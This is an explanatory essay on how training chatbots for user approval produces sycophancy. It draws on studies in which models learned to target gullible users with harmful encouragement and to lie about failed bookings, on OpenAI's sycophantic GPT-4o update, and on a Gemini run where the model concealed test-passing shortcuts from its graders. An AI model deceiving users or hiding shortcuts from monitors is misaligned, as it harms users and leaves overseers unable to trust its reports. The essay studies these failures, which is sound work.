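Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. The model learns to predict text, then to imitate example conversations, and then to produce answers that people prefer. The last stage often uses *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward function, which scores answers. Fitting it requires an assumption about how people choose, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) explains. The usual formula gives the probability that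 people pick the higher-scoring answer as 1 / (1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the difference between the two scores. If the difference is 2 points, they pick that answer about 88 per cent of the time. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Companies can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. Either way, the score depends on whether people liked an answer, and they may not know whether it was true.

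### Targeting the users who can be won over

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns when it is trained to get good ratings from users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers retrained the model on the rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

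They chose four settings in which a harmful answer could earn a better rating than a good one.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot that he wants to take drugs or steal | Supporting the plan | To encourage him, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user asks for a flight, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of travelling |
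| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. This was least realistic in the therapy setting, since many real people would value a difficult truth, so the researchers repeated that experiment with only 2 per cent of users susceptible. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while still giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice, because this earned the best ratings. The susceptible users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to single them out when the descriptions contained no such hints.

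Behaviour like this is hard to find by sampling. An inspector who read 50 conversations chosen at random would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed it, because the model's scores were the same as before training. A governor rewarded for residents' satisfaction could similarly serve most of them well while pacifying the few who are susceptible.

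Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in ordinary safety training, up to 75 per cent of the data, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour. It also improved the model's results on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking experiment, where the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began asking users whether they really wanted to go. A governor that could not lie to a tenant about her claim might likewise persuade her not to make it.

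When the researchers let the model reason in writing before it answered, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. An overseer reading that reasoning would therefore have seen what looked like concern for the user.

Williams and colleagues got similar results with several larger models. But they acknowledge that their simulated users don't represent real ones in every setting, and the models are now old. Companies also combine ratings with other training signals that might restrain this behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI changed that mixture in a way that weakened the restraint.

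### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the update made the model noticeably more prone to *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

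OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated test results looked good, though none of the tests checked specifically for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI went with the users over the testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

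The user trial could hardly have caught the mistake, because a model that has become worse by pleasing people too much will look better when they are asked whether they are pleased. The testers were judging whether the model behaved as it should, and they had noticed a problem that the ratings could not measure. But like Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit, they could only report it, and nobody had to resolve it before the launch.

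On Sunday 27 April, after monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback had helped cause the fault, but it may also have helped expose it. The story was also attracting public attention, and several journalists who wanted to cover it contacted Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI.

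OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when users liked the model. That would give a tester's objection much more weight, but the company would still decide whether it was serious enough.

### How sycophantic newer models are

A company can instruct a model to play devil's advocate, but without such instructions, models tend to take the user's side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When users described harmful acts, including deceitful and illegal ones, the models endorsed them 47 per cent of the time, according to Stanford's summary of the research (2026).

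Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Yet they rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model that gave them more, and were more willing to use it again, according to the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. If companies train on such ratings, they will reward answers that leave users on worse terms with other people.

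Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one told to be more sycophantic, and some to neither. The ordinary chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for a participant's first inclination than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions, 82 per cent had expected them to move apart.

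Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect flattery and allow for it, while still learning something from the answers. Most of this benefit disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot, which participants also found less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also sent their opening questions to 102 other models from 17 companies and saw no sign that models were becoming more sycophantic over time.

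The two studies are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main result compares a mildly sycophantic model with no advice. People can also discount praise for an investment plan more easily than praise for their side of a quarrel. But discounting works only if they can still get the missing information. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot still mentioned opposing arguments, and people changed their choices more when it gave a larger share of them. By contrast, nobody could have worked out from the booking assistant's cheerful reply that the booking had failed.

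Training on approval may not be the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. The table shows the average percentages across the three models, with higher percentages meaning more sycophancy.

| Test | After learning to predict text | After example conversations | After preference training | Final model |
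|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user disputes it | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Validates or defers to the user when giving advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Most of the sycophancy was in place before preference training began. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues therefore put more of the responsibility on developers, who choose the example conversations, and less on the people who rate answers. This is compatible with the results of Williams and colleagues, who trained far harder on a much worse signal. Yang and colleagues' finding means that a city could remove satisfaction from its AI governor's objective and still get a flatterer, if the governor had learned from examples of officials who flattered people.

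### Training people to give feedback

A learning system gets people's preferences wrong if they don't choose in the way its formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left the model as it was and tested whether the people giving feedback could learn to choose that way.

Participants compared short clips of a vehicle that lost a point for every move, gained one for each coin and earned 50 for reaching a goal. Suppose one vehicle wastes moves on a detour for a coin, while another drives straight towards the goal but the clip ends before it arrives. The first vehicle has more points when the clips end, even though the second made better decisions. An algorithm that assumes people compare points will draw the wrong conclusion from someone who compares decisions.

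The researchers tried three ways of getting people to conform to an assumption. They showed one group the relevant numbers for each clip, trained a second group to apply the intended rule, and changed only the wording of the question for a third. The first two methods worked well, but the new wording helped only in some cases. In a follow-up, people who had learned a rule in one game had to apply it in another. They failed to do this for one of the rules, perhaps because they were tired.

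Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they were trying to change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. A city would do something similar if it told tenants that a useful complaint gives the date of the missed payment. The date could help the governor find the cause.

But people can lose a way to express an objection without changing their minds. If the governor's method assumed that every complaint was about a late payment, and the city taught tenants to complain in that form, tenants would have no way to say that the re-registration rule was unfair. The researchers could check whether the algorithm had learned the right goal because the points in their game were fixed, an advantage that no city has. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who knew they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement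 to teach it a norm. Residents who knew that a governor was learning from their complaints might do the same.

### An accidental penalty on admitting shortcuts

Many models now reason in writing before they answer, which lets developers see how they reached a result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. A shortcut might be a program that passes its tests without doing the job.

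*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a page of forum comments, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over a training run in which the grader could see the model's reasoning, the model's discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

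If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 80 of them, down from about 89, and left 46 unmentioned, up from 11. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have concluded that it was cheating less.

A penalty for each complaint would have the same flaw, since it would punish the report of a problem and could leave the problem unsolved. But the parallel is limited, because Google's model was reporting on its own behaviour, like an official who loses marks for admitting a mistake, while complaints come from other people. A governor would have to influence those people to make the complaints disappear. The run was also small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

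Similar accidents may do less damage. OpenAI discovered that graders could read the reasoning in some of its training runs, and presented evidence that this had not made its models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The results may differ because a grader that can read the reasoning does not necessarily penalize it. Google has a policy of not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning, and gives the accidental run as an example of why.

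### From chatbots to governors

Researchers could test more directly whether an AI governor would preserve opposition by putting a language model in charge of a simulated city, giving it critics, and varying how much each complaint lowered the model's score. They could count how often it fixed problems and how often it made complaining harder. A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that made a model a ruler facing opposition. The closest match, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), concerns cooperation in groups of models with elected leaders.

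Until somebody runs such an experiment, chatbots are the best available evidence about how AI systems respond to a reward for approval. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a control incentive affected a model's behaviour because training made the answers that earned good ratings more common. Nobody told the model to look for gullible users, and it did not need a long-term plan.

We can't infer from chatbots how strong this effect would be in a governor. In some ways a governor would be more dangerous. Tenants can't change cities as easily as users can switch chatbots. A governor could also change the complaints desk, the opening hours and the payments, whereas a chatbot can only talk to the people who rate it. OpenAI could withdraw its model within about a day because it had authority over the model and still had the old version. A city would need similar authority over its governor,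 and restoring the old software would not give people back the homes the governor had evicted them from.

An AI governor might be easier to keep honest in other ways. A chatbot company seldom learns whether its chatbot's advice worked, so it relies heavily on whether people liked the advice. A city can check whether rent payments arrived and how many families lost their homes. It could score its governor mostly on those records, although officials would have to stop the governor from controlling them.

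There is good evidence that training can reduce these problems. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In Yang and colleagues' tests, all three models were less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure after the last stage of training than after the first. That comparison is rough, because after the first stage models have only learned to predict text and often answer incoherently. But two of the three also improved after they had learned from example conversations.

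The same models became more likely to agree with users' opinions. One possible reason is that the questions about facts came from mathematics and medicine, where developers can check the answer and reward a model for standing by it, but political opinions have no answer key. If so, it could be easier to train an AI governor to tell a tenant honestly whether her payment was late than whether the rule that delayed it was fair.
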